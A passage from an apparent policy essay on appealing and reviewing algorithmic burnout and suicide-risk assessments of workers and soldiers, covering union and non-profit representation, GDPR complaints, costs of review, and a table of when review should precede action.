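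A reviewer who knows that someone died will easily see warning signs in the file. To guard against this, the institution could mix the file with those of similar people who came to no harm and withhold the outcomes until the reviewer has assessed every file. People who survived a suicide attempt should be able to refuse a review of their own case.

In England and Wales, a coroner whose investigation reveals a risk of further deaths must report it to whoever could reduce that risk, and the recipient normally has 56 days to reply. The coroner can make an employer explain publicly what it will do, but cannot order it to change an assessment tool's threshold.

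### People who cannot appeal for themselves

People whom a tool correctly identifies as exhausted or suicidal are the least able to gather documents and meet deadlines for an appeal. Even people who are well may not use a formal appeal. The Houston union's president identified twelve members whose permanent contracts the district had moved to end because of low scores. All twelve resigned, retired or accepted reassignment without going through termination proceedings.

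Representatives can act for one person, with that person's consent, or challenge the tool on behalf of everyone it affects. The Houston union did the second, and the district did not dispute its right to sue. Because the union asked for an order against the use of the scores, rather than for damages, it did not have to wait for more teachers to lose their jobs. In a case brought by Italian unions, a Bologna court ruled in 2020 that Deliveroo's system unlawfully penalised riders who missed shifts, even through illness or a strike.

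The GDPR also lets people authorise a non-profit organisation to complain on their behalf. The Dutch fine against Uber followed a complaint by the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights group, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. EU countries can let such groups complain without anyone's authorisation, which would help people who are too ill or too frightened to complain themselves.

A union's aims can differ from a member's. For example, the union may want a public ruling against a burnout assessment tool, while the nurse it represents wants her night shifts back without publicity. The union should therefore be free to challenge the tool using anonymous figures, but it should need the nurse's permission to use her file. Staff could name a representative before they become ill, and the hospital could suspend its appeal deadlines during sick leave.

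Where soldiers cannot unionise, as in the United States, they need a different arrangement. Germany has a parliamentary commissioner for the armed forces, whom any soldier can contact without going through a superior. Such a commissioner could investigate a risk tool after complaints from several units, even if no soldier wanted to appeal.

### When action can come before review

The cost of a review is a weak reason to refuse one when an assessment has made a lasting change to someone's pay. Appeals do take time from staff who could otherwise be helping people. If ten nurses appealed and each case took three hours of a reviewer's time at £40 an hour, the hospital would spend £1,200. But if each nurse had lost £144 a week, together they would lose £1,440 every week.

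Delay is a stronger objection. A commander cannot wait two weeks for a reviewer when a soldier with access to a weapon has just told a clinician that he intends to kill himself. But acting before a review also harms people. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, in which nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those workers were later cleared of wrongdoing. The survey relies on self-reports, but it suggests that suspending people before investigating can cost many of them income for no good reason.

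The timing of a review should depend on how urgent the danger is and how easily the institution can reverse its action.

| Action | When the review should happen |
|---|---|
| Offer of counselling | Only if the person asks, since they can refuse the offer |
| Lasting change of shift or pay | Before the change |
| Temporary removal of a weapon after a clinician finds immediate danger | Within about three days, after which the restriction ends unless the reviewer renews it |
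| Dismissal | Before the person loses the job |

An urgent restriction should be no wider than the danger requires. A soldier can give up a weapon for three days without losing his pay, his posting or his place on a promotion list.

The same approach would have worked for the nurse. If her manager feared she was too tired to work safely that night, the manager could have sent her home on full pay and spoken to her the next day. If the hospital wanted to keep her on day shifts during an appeal, it could have kept paying her night premium. With a two-week limit on the review, even a hopeless appeal would have cost the hospital only £288 in premiums. Paying the premium would also have given the hospital, rather than the nurse, a financial reason to decide quickly.
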